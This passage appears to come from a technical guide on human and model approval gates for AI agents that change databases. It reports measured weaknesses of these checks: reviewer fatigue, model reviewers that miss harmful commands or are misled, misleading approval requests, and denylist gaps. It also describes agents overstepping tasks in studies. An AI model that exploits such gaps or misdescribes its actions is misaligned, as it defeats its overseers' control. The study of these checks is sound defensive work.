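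With these figures, asking is better than allowing once the loss exceeds 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6) ≈ $417. An administrator can convert this threshold into a row limit. If repairing one wrongly changed order costs $4, the limit is about 104 orders, close to the 100-row limit in the shop's rule on updates.

People rarely know *p* or *q*, because the chance of a wrong action varies with the agent and the task, and the chance of catching it depends on the reviewer and on what the request shows. However, a rough guess is often enough to choose a verdict. With the other figures from the last case, asking is the best choice for any *p* between about 1 in 6,000 and 9%. A rough guess gives a much less certain estimate of the remaining risk. If reviewers catch only 10% of wrong actions instead of 60%, asking is still the best choice, but the average loss from missed errors rises from $400 to $900.

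The cost of a review should include the cost of waiting for a reviewer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assumes that a person is available in each period with probability *a*, so the expected wait is 1/*a* periods. If a reviewer has a one in four chance of being free in any hour, the expected wait is four hours. At $3 per hour of delay, this adds $12 and raises the full cost of a review from $5 to $17. Asking is then better than allowing the action only if the loss would exceed about $1,417.

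Real reviewers also refuse some share *r* of correct actions, so asking loses a further (1 − *p*)*rV*. In the last case, asking is better than allowing unless the reviewer refuses more than about 30% of correct actions.

Averages can also hide a loss that the business couldn't survive. A 2% chance of losing $50,000 and a certain loss of $1,000 have the same expected loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a loss above a set amount is also below a limit.

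The rule also treats each action separately, although one mistake can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the share of actions that a person should review. If errors don't spread, the formula recommends reviewing every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. This matches the condition *pqL* > *c* for a reviewer who catches every error. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from a single action is less than the cost of reviewing it. In the paper's example, the expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That figure depends on an assumed rate of spread, which a team would have to estimate for its own agent.

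### What the request must show

A reviewer needs five items to judge a deletion. For statement C, the request could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact statement | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2024-01-01';` |
| Environment | Production, the shop's main database |
| Rows affected | About 180,000 in `orders` and 540,000 in `order_items` |
| Reason | The operations manager's request, "tidy up old orders", and the agent's explanation |
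| How to undo it | Copy the rows of both tables back from last night's backup |

An approval request should quote the user's words under "reason" so that the reviewer can compare them with the statement. OpenAI advises developers to give a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it, since important lines are easy to miss in a long request.

Alibaba Cloud's change ticket contains most of these items. According to its *Standard data change*, the requester must enter the database, the SQL, a reason and an estimate of the affected rows, and may add a script that reverses the change. DMS then makes its own estimate and shows a red warning if the two numbers differ. An administrator can also block such tickets.

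Comparing the number of rows the agent expects to affect with the database's count is a useful test of whether the agent understands its own statement. If the agent expects to delete 500 orders and the database finds 180,000, either the condition is wrong or the agent misunderstands the data. But Alibaba Cloud's *Lock-free DML operation* suggests getting the estimate from a count query. An agent that runs the same count as the gate will report the same number, even if it has misunderstood the task. The agent should therefore state how many rows it expects before it counts them.

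The approval card in GitLab's beta feature shows only the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. If the tool is called `run_sql`, the reviewer can't judge the request unless the description includes the SQL statement and its effects.

#### The agent's explanation and the gate's facts

An agent can explain why it wants to delete something, and a gate can't measure that reason. The agent's account of what the statement will do is less reliable. If the agent wrongly believes that C deletes only cancelled orders, its explanation will repeat the mistake, and a reviewer who reads only the explanation won't notice it.

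tonychang04 (2026), in *feat(cli): human-in-the-loop guard for dangerous operations (POC)*, keeps the two apart. The proposal adds a guard to the command-line tool of InsForge, a platform that hosts databases and other services. Fixed rules decide which commands need approval, and the agent can make their verdict stricter but not more lenient. The approval page shows the table's size, its row count and the objects that depend on it, all measured in the live database. The agent's reason and recommendation are in a separate part of the page. If an agent requests a destructive command without giving a reason, the guard tells it to try again with one before bothering a person.

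Measured facts can be wrong too. Automated reviewers of the InsForge code reported that, for a call with several `DROP` statements, the page measured only the first table but labeled the result as measured. They also found that a failed lookup produced an empty list, so the page could show that nothing depended on a table when this was unknown. The gate should label each number with what it covers.

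*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared the two kinds of request using language models, not people, as reviewers. The models refused 30% of bad requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw a card generated from the call. The paper also simulated a reviewer who believes the agent's text whenever it is visible. For that reviewer, the card didn't help until the agent's explanation was removed, and then the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 54% to 5%. The explanation should therefore come after the facts and be clearly labelled. The paper recommends putting it in a collapsed box.

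### What keeps an approval valid

Even a genuine approval may not cover the action that runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that ran. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

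European payment rules deal with the same problem. The code that authorizes a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes it invalid. Kodathala and colleagues apply this idea to agents in several steps:

1. The gate converts the call to a standard form and stores it.
2. It computes a digest of the stored call, a short string that changes if any argument changes.
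3. The approval covers that digest, with an expiry time.
4. The gate runs the stored call, not a new copy from the agent, and marks the approval as used.

If the agent changes the date in statement C, the digest no longer matches and the new statement needs its own approval. Each approval should also work only once, because a second run of the same deletion could remove rows that someone has added since the first run. *Agenra* counts an approval as used even if the tool fails, as it does with its budgets.

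DMS protects the approved text more simply. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Ticket management*, the requester can edit submitted SQL only if the automatic check fails. Once a ticket passes the check, DMS therefore runs the same statement that the administrator approved.

An approval should name the person who gave it, and the agent must not be able to approve its own request. In new Bytebase projects, neither the creator of a request nor the last person to edit the change may approve it, unless an administrator allows them to. This check works only if the agent has its own account. If the agent uses a manager's account, the software can't distinguish the manager's approvals from the agent's.

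Developers can also leave the person out by accident. OpenAI's sample code prints the name of each tool awaiting approval and approves it immediately, where a real application would ask someone. Anyone who copies the sample unchanged gets a pause with no human review. Automatic checks don't replace human approval either. Bytebase states that passing its SQL review neither approves nor deploys a change.

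#### Checking again before the change

Suppose an administrator approves C in the afternoon, when it matches 180,000 orders. That evening, a colleague imports the records of a shop the company has bought, and C now matches 240,000 orders. The statement hasn't changed, so its digest still matches the approved one, but the administrator never agreed to delete the extra 60,000 orders.

Santos-Grueiro found that two widely used agent toolkits, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside data. He argues that the check and the change should happen in one indivisible operation, because the approval or the data could change between a separate check and the deletion. For C, this means comparing the row counts inside the deletion's own transaction.

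The gate must also check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose the administrator approves C again after the import, then withdraws the new approval. The afternoon approval is still active but predates the import, and the evening approval matches the current data but has been withdrawn, so neither permits the deletion. A gate that checks separately for an active approval and for an approval that matches the current data would wrongly allow it.

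The selected orders can change while the row count stays the same, since some orders may leave the selection as others enter it. When the exact rows matter, the gate can save their order numbers with the approval and delete only the saved orders that still meet the condition.

### One statement, a batch or a plan

Suppose the agent splits C into 12 statements, one for each month of 2023, to avoid locking too many rows at once. A person could approve the statements individually, as a batch or as part of a plan.

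| Scope | What the person approves | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single statement | One exact statement | The person knows exactly what will run | The person may stop reading after several similar requests |
| Batch | A fixed list of exact statements | One review covers related changes | One bad statement can hide among 11 good ones |
| Plan | A goal and the steps toward it | The person can judge whether the whole approach makes sense | The plan may not determine the statements |

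At $5 per review, approving 12 statements separately costs $60. Approving them as a batch costs less and lets the reviewer see the total number of rows, which individual requests don't show. The gate should reject any statement that isn't on the approved list.

DMS can pause a batch after its first statement succeeds so that someone can inspect the result. It can also undo all the changes if a statement fails, but this option is off by default and doesn't cover schema changes. With the option off, if a batch deletes data month by month and the July statement fails, the deletions for January to June remain in place.

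When a change covers several databases, Bytebase finds the first approval rule in its list that matches any of them and applies that rule to the whole change. A rule that waives approval for test databases could therefore also waive it for a production database in the same change, if the administrator had put it above the rule for production. Bytebase advises putting rules for higher-risk changes first, which avoids the problem.

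Apache ShardingSphere's *Rule Change Flow* describes plan approval for changes to database configuration. The user reviews the generated statements and their scope, previews the change without affecting the running system, and confirms it. Approving the plan gives the user as much control as a batch approval because the plan contains the statements.

A plan written in plain words, such as "delete the old orders, then rebuild the monthly totals", gives the reviewer less control because many different statements would fit it, including some that delete the wrong rows. The reviewer can use the plan to correct a misunderstanding early, but the gate should still hold the destructive statements when the agent proposes them.

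A limited grant is between these options and permits any call that fits a written pattern. Kodathala and colleagues require a grant to fix every argument except those it explicitly leaves open within a bound, and to limit how many times it can be used and for how long. The shop could permit 12 deletions from `orders`, each for one month of 2023 and at most 20,000 rows, until 6 p.m. that day. This is safer than an "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues point out that such a button widens an agent's permissions without any mechanism for narrowing them again.

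Carelessly approving a grant does more damage than carelessly approving a single call, because the grant also covers later calls. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried to use a grant for a new recipient. Offering grants cut the attacker's success rate from 20% to 0% when the reviewer read the important fields but sometimes missed a change. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the reviewer sometimes approved without reading.

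### Making the action easier to undo

Reducing the loss *L* can remove the need to ask. With the earlier figures, asking is better than allowing only when *L* exceeds $417. If the shop can reverse a wrong deletion for $200, a review costs $5 but prevents an average loss of only 0.02 × 0.6 × $200 = $2.40.

#### A dry run in a transaction

The gate can run a deletion, measure its effects and cancel it:

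```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2024-01-01';
ROLLBACK;
```

The database reports the number of deleted orders before the rollback restores them. If the gate also counts the rows in `order_items` before and after the deletion, it can tell how many the cascade deleted. The gate should finish the dry run before it asks a person for approval, because an open transaction locks the affected rows and prevents other programs from changing them.

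A rollback restores tables but can't recall an email that a trigger has sent or reverse a change in another system. In PostgreSQL, a dry run can include `DROP TABLE`. In MySQL, dropping a permanent table commits the transaction automatically, so the gate must never dry-run `DROP` there.

#### A copy of the database

The agent can work on a recent copy of the database instead of production. The reviewer can then open the shop's software on the copy and notice, for example, that an annual sales report is now empty, which a row count wouldn't show. If the result is right, the gate runs the same statements in production.

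Production will have changed since someone made the copy, so the gate has to check the row counts again. The copy also contains customers' real data, so it needs the same access rules as production. If the team removes personal details, some statements may behave differently on the copy.

#### Soft deletion

Soft deletion marks rows as deleted and leaves them in the table. The shop would add a column named `deleted_at` to `orders` and replace C with an update:

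`UPDATE orders SET deleted_at = now() WHERE created_at < '2024-01-01' AND deleted_at IS NULL;`

The shop's software then ignores any order with a value in that column. Someone can undo the change by clearing the value for the orders marked at that moment. No cascade occurs because the orders still exist.

Every program that reads the table has to ignore the marked rows, and a report that doesn't will include deleted orders. A scheduled job can permanently remove marked rows after, say, 30 days to free storage and meet legal duties to erase data. The job can use an account that the agent can't access.

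The shop's rules would also need to change. They permit updates of at most 100 rows, so the gate would refuse this one. A new rule could permit larger updates that only set `deleted_at`, provided the agent has no permission to delete rows outright.

By default, DMS saves the old data in a backup script before each `UPDATE` or `DELETE`. The same kind of ticket can run `TRUNCATE`, which empties the whole table but gets no backup script. In Alibaba Cloud's example, the script saves only rows from the table named in the statement, so it probably wouldn't include the rows that C deletes from `order_items`. For cases without a backup script, Alibaba Cloud's *Data tracking* describes using the database's logs to build a script that reverses inserts, updates and deletions.

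#### A delay before deletion

A gate can give tables a delay like Railway's 48-hour wait for storage volumes. For statement D, it could rename the table instead of dropping it:

`ALTER TABLE orders_backup RENAME TO orders_backup_drop_after_30_nov;`

A scheduled job drops the table after the deadline. Renaming the table immediately is better than waiting until then, because a program that still uses the old name will fail while the data still exists, and someone can restore the name in a second. But a program that runs only once a quarter may not fail until after the deadline, so the delay has to be longer than the longest gap between uses.

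DMS can schedule a change for later, and closing the ticket before then cancels the change. Unlike renaming the table, scheduling gives no early warning, because nothing changes until the deletion runs.

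## Do approvals catch mistakes, and can a model give them?

The cost rule for requesting approval assumed a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong actions. In recent experiments, reviewers caught from 14% to 76%. At 14%, a $5 review pays for itself only if a wrong action would cost more than about $1,800, compared with $417 at 60%.

### Approval rates and detection rates

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure shows whether people review carefully, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are mistakes, and two reviewers each approve 97% of them. A careful reviewer could refuse all 10 mistakes and 20 harmless requests, while a careless one who refuses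 30 requests at random would catch 0.3 mistakes on average.

Researchers usually measure detection by planting bad requests, so that they know which ones should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

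Two smaller experiments found much better detection. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each and varied how much information the requests showed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

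| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan, group asked about every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 | 80 | 34 |
| Bad requests | One per session | Half | 7 of 18 |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 45.0% to 75.8% | 59.6% |
| Good requests approved | Not published | 91.7% to 85.8% | 94.1% |

The share of bad requests probably explains part of the gap, since someone who has just seen one bad request will look more carefully at the next. Real agents rarely make bad requests, so Anthropic's setup is closer to ordinary work in that respect. But its testers weren't protecting their own code, and a developer with a real database at stake might read more closely.

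Yan's figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. Of the 34 people asked about every action, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, although nobody had requested the deletion. 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, but some of them may have liked the idea rather than missed a mistake.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded them and found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

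### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Reading takes time and nearly always leads to the same answer, so people learn to skip it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of that drop, because testers who approve without reading reach 50 prompts sooner.

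Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking.

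Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They may reject many of those plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they found an error, but the rejections show that people read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on the task's risk, their trust in the agent, the time they have and how tired they are.

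Researchers described the same habits long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues recount that Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. But people don't inevitably ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effect of a security warning depends strongly on its design.

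Little of this work has been tested directly with agents. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is the closest to a test of habituation. Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically improve attention. In one group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten to the participant. That group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the group that saw all 18. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

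Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's conclusion without checking it, is also largely untested here. Hossain and colleagues propose giving reviewers deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they notice. They also cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence.

### Requests that misdescribe the action

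An agent that misunderstands its own statement will misdescribe it in the approval request. An attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's data may also get the agent to describe a harmful action as routine.

A request can also mislead even when everything in it is true. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in the request all look right.

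Statement E has the same problem, because its effect depends on what the agent loaded into `orders_to_keep` several calls earlier. The reviewer therefore needs to see more than the exact statement.

The remedy is again to build the request from the gate's own records, this time including earlier calls. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions:

| What the request shows | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
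|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them around the effect may have reduced bad approvals further, by an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points. The interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more, so chance could explain the difference between the last two rows. For mistakes that depended on a chain of several steps, 7 of 30 bad requests were approved with each version.

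The gate could show this message for E: "This deletes every order not listed in `orders_to_keep`. The agent filled that table at 14:05, and it holds 210,000 rows. E would delete 390,000 of 600,000 orders." A manager who expected to keep all 420,000 orders from 2024 onwards might notice that half of them are missing from the table.

The gate's summary can be wrong too. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which produces these summaries, missed 7 of 120 bad actions and reported "unknown" for six more. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the summary would probably approve the actions it missed. The approval request should therefore link each claim in the summary to the recorded events behind it.

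### Three model reviewers

A model reviewer is a language model that judges an agent's proposed action in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model reviewer, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Ordinary permission rules still run first, and file reads and edits inside the project pass without review. Shell commands and most other actions go to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

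The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for its action, and removes tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about it and decides. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something else, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

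Removing tool outputs also removes information the classifier could use. In the shop, it would receive "tidy up old orders" and the text of statement C, but not the query result showing the agent that 180,000 orders matched. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by giving the classifier a code repository's current status before any command that could discard unsaved work. A database gate could likewise count the matching rows itself and give the classifier the number.

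The second pass cut false blocks from 8.5% of harmless calls to 0.4%, but it raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%. The missed actions come from a set of 52 in which agents had gone beyond what Anthropic employees asked for. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second pass could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not asked it to overwrite the shared history. The request "Tidy up old orders" is just as vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, and Yan notes that auto mode missed some actions it should have escalated.

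*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a separate agent that reviews only OpenAI Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and Auto-review checked the other 720. It refused seven. Codex found another way forward in four of the seven and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so people answered three requests instead of 720.

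Auto-review accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been mistakes that users approved without reading, so its rate of false blocks may be lower than 0.9%. It missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it, and they don't regard it as a security guarantee. It also doesn't review deletions inside the sandbox.

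Google Cloud offers semantic governance policies, which administrators write in plain English. A model reads each proposed tool call alongside the user's prompt, the conversation history, the list of tools and the written policies. It allows the call only if the call fits both the user's intent and the policies, though an administrator can turn off the intent check. It can't hold a call for human approval. One of Google's examples forbids automated refunds above $75, which Cedar or Rego could enforce exactly and consistently. A model is more useful for policies that can't be written as a comparison.

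| | Missed bad actions | Falsely blocked good actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 17% of 52 real cases; 11% of the commands shown to testers | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% of synthetic cases | At most 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Google's semantic governance | Not published | Not published |

These figures don't show which reviewer is better, since the companies used different test cases. Each company also measured its own product. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack agents with planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models with permission checks bypassed, so the result shows little about the reviewer. Willison (2026), a blogger who had predicted a major coding agent security disaster for 2026, wants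 more independent confirmation.

### Effects that the reviewer can't read

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode independently, with another company's model as the classifier. They used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. In a separate example, the user asks the agent to run `make migrate`, and the script behind it also drops three tables. The command matches the user's request, so the reviewer has no reason to object based on its text.

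Making the reviewer stricter doesn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues gave a model the full conversation but no information about what commands did, it blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to the harmful ones. When it also saw what the command had done in a trial run, it blocked 1.0% of them, and harmful outcomes fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The dry run in a transaction gives the same kind of evidence for a database statement.

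### Rules, people and models compared

| | Written rules | People | Model reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same facts give the same verdict | Varies between people and with fatigue | Good on clear cases, poor on hard ones |
| Grasp of the user's intent | Only what an author anticipated | Best if the reviewer made the request | Good for explicit requests, weak for vague ones |
| Speed | Milliseconds | 16 to 39 seconds in one study, plus the wait | About 3 seconds |
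| Shared errors | A faulty rule affects every matching call | Tired reviewers miss the same kinds of things | A blind spot affects every session, and the agent may share it |

Rules are the best choice when the facts are enough to decide whether to allow an action. A team can test the rules, replay old traffic through them and prove some of their properties, and a persuasive argument can't change their result.

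Only a person can say what "old orders" was supposed to mean. A person can also open the shop's software, ask a colleague or refuse because something looks odd. None of the experiments tested this advantage fully, because the participants judged other people's invented tasks.

A model reviewer doesn't get tired. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat in long sessions, while the testers' fell. A model can also connect a plain English request to a SQL statement, which a rule can't do. But its verdicts are less predictable than a rule's. Yan had a model classify 20 tools by what they could do, ten times each. The labels for the ten clear tools never changed, but the action labels for five of the ten difficult tools varied between runs.

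A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same mistakes as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers approved 110 of them. Having a person also review the commands auto mode approved would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If an agent and a model reviewer misread a request in the same way, their mistakes may overlap just as much, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

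### Dividing the work

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems on agent permissions in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found that few combined formal rules, predictable enforcement and little work for the user. A gate can come close to all three by using rules to decide the clear cases and sending only the rest to a reviewer.

In the shop, rules allow statements A and B and deny D without review, and no reviewer can overturn the denial. C goes to a model reviewer, along with the manager's words and the gate's row counts. The reviewer refuses C because the agent chose the 2024 cutoff itself, so the agent asks the manager which orders count as old. After the manager names a date, the agent proposes a new statement. The gate sends it to a person for approval because the deletion is large and in production. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement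 for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

The team's rules determine how many calls a person reviews. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls a day and five are harmful mistakes. Broad rules send 20% of calls to a person, including all five mistakes. Narrower rules send 2% but miss one of the five. Assume the person takes 33 seconds per request and, as in Anthropic's experiment, catches 17% of mistakes in the first 50 requests and 5% after that.

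| | 20% held | 2% held |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | 20 |
| Average gap in an eight-hour day | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Reading time | 1 hour 50 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Mistakes among the requests | 5 | 4 |
| Mistakes caught, on average | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The person catches more mistakes when the narrower rules cut the number of requests to a tenth, even though those rules let one mistake run without review. More than four of the five mistakes still get through under either set of rules. These catch rates come from shell commands shown as plain text, so the person should catch more when a request includes row counts and the user's own words.

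Suppose a model reviewer checks the 200 unclear calls and misses 17% of the mistakes. If its refusals are final, it stops about four of the five mistakes. If it passes those four to a person who catches 17%, the person stops only 0.7 of the five. Yan's experiment had this flaw, because the model flagged all seven excessive actions but could only refer them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A refusal should therefore stand until the user explicitly asks for the refused action, and clicking "approve" shouldn't be enough to reverse it.

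## How much damage do gates prevent in tests?

The AEGIS tests measured how many planted attacks a gate blocked. Kaya and colleagues measured how much data survives an agent's ordinary mistakes, which matters more to a business whose agent isn't under attack. They tested first with mistakes they had written in advance and then with live agents.

### Scripted mistakes

One test used a synthetic shop with customers, orders and payments, split into production and staging areas. Every 50th row of the production data was marked as protected, and a mistake counted as a loss if it deleted or altered any of those rows. The test included 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting too many rows and cleaning up the wrong environment. A script ran them, without a model, on four relational databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. One of the 22, a setting that deletes data later, didn't apply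 to any of the four databases.

The researchers compared these protections:

- a least-privilege account that can read, insert, update and delete rows but can't run `TRUNCATE` or change the schema
- a simple denylist that searches the statement for dangerous keywords
- a stronger denylist that first standardizes comments and spacing, then searches for a wider set of patterns
- the least-privilege account and the stronger denylist together.

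SQLite has no user accounts, so the comparison covers only the other three databases. A case is one mistake on one database. With no protection, 53 cases permanently destroyed protected rows. The table shows how many of those cases each protection prevented.

| Class of mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Simple denylist | Stronger denylist | Least privilege and stronger denylist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
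| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mass deletion | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Schema change | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Drop using a found administrator password | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staging cleanup run against production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement forms that the denylist is known to miss | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
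| Drop inside a transaction that the script then cancels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The combination prevented 41 of the 53 losses, but that total depends on which mistakes the researchers chose to write, so the results for each class are more useful.

Every protection stopped all the object drops, because `DROP` needs its own permission and is an obvious keyword. Least privilege stopped none of the mass updates, because an account that may update one row may update all of them. The stronger denylist stopped all six, but that score overstates how well it works. One of its rules refuses updates without a `WHERE` clause, and none of the mass updates in the test had one. The same people wrote the rule and the mistakes in the same week, as they point out themselves. The result doesn't cover updates whose `WHERE` clause is too broad.

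Least privilege did better on schema changes because it forbids all of them, including the ones a user wants. The denylist missed a change that converted a column to a narrower type, which can destroy data even though the statement contains no dangerous-looking word. In the password cases, the permissions on the agent's own account had no effect because the statement ran under the administrator's account. The denylist blocked the statement only because it contained `DROP`, so an ordinary deletion using the same password would have gone through.

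Neither approach stopped the staging cleanup that ran against production. The statement was a plain deletion that the account was allowed to make, and the only thing wrong with it was where it ran. The shop's rule on production deletions would hold such a statement, because the gate gets the environment from a label on the connection. A row count might have caught some of the six mass deletions that got past both protections. But these are predictions, because Kaya and colleagues didn't test a gate that parses statements, counts rows or reads a label.

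*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested a rule that is a little closer to such a gate. The rule compares the write operations and target tables in a statement with a list of permitted combinations. On PostgreSQL, it refused an explicit extra write in all nine runs. In other test cases, triggers change the data, and a rule like this can't detect those changes.

### Undoing the damage

None of the four relational databases can undo a committed mistake unless someone has prepared for it. Without preparation, 17 of the 21 mistakes caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on each of MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of the 17 applicable mistakes on SQLite. After Kaya and colleagues set up the minimum backup that each vendor documents, no protected rows were permanently lost on any of the four.

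On PostgreSQL, the administrator copies the whole database and then archives its log of changes. After a mistake, the administrator restores the copy and replays the log up to the moment before the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, the administrator does much the same with an export of the data and a log of later changes. SQLite has no log to replay, so its backup was a plain copy of the database file. Restoring that copy loses everything written since it was made.

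The perfect score shows only that the documented recipes work. It doesn't estimate how often recovery succeeds in a business, because the researchers took each backup just after loading the data and nobody used the shop before the mistake. In a working shop, restoring the whole database to 14:05 also removes the orders that customers placed after 14:05, so someone has to merge the restored rows with the newer orders. Recovery also depends on logs from before the mistake. MySQL keeps its log by default, but an administrator must have already turned on log archiving in PostgreSQL or the log itself in MariaDB.

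A restore can also leave part of the damage in place. One scripted mistake created a new administrator account. Restoring PostgreSQL removed the account, but restoring MySQL or MariaDB did not, because their exports covered only the application's databases. After an incident on MySQL or MariaDB, somebody should check the list of accounts as well as the data.

#### Transactional schema changes

With no backup, the four databases differed on only one mistake. The script opened a transaction, dropped the orders table and cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite treat most schema changes as part of the transaction, so they restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before a schema change, so there was nothing left to cancel and the table was lost. When the script deleted the rows instead of dropping the table, all four databases restored them.

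PostgreSQL can't run some statements, such as `DROP DATABASE`, inside a transaction. A gate that does dry runs therefore needs a list of the statements that its database can roll back.

#### Automatic snapshots

Some other databases keep a copy of a table when a statement would destroy it. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot of a table before emptying or dropping it, unless an administrator has turned this off. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, and an administrator can restore it during that time.

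In the tests with live agents, Cassandra's snapshots undid the loss in 82 of 83 trials. The remaining loss came from an update, and Cassandra takes no snapshots for updates or row deletions. The researchers tested recovery by replaying each agent's statements and trying to restore the data seconds later. If nobody noticed the loss of a ClickHouse table for ten minutes, the table could not be recovered.

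### Live agents with less authority

In the live trials, Kaya and colleagues gave a simple agent tasks on nine systems: PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite, Cassandra, ClickHouse, the document store MongoDB, the key-value store Valkey, the message system Apache Kafka and the search engine OpenSearch. They ran the agent on four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

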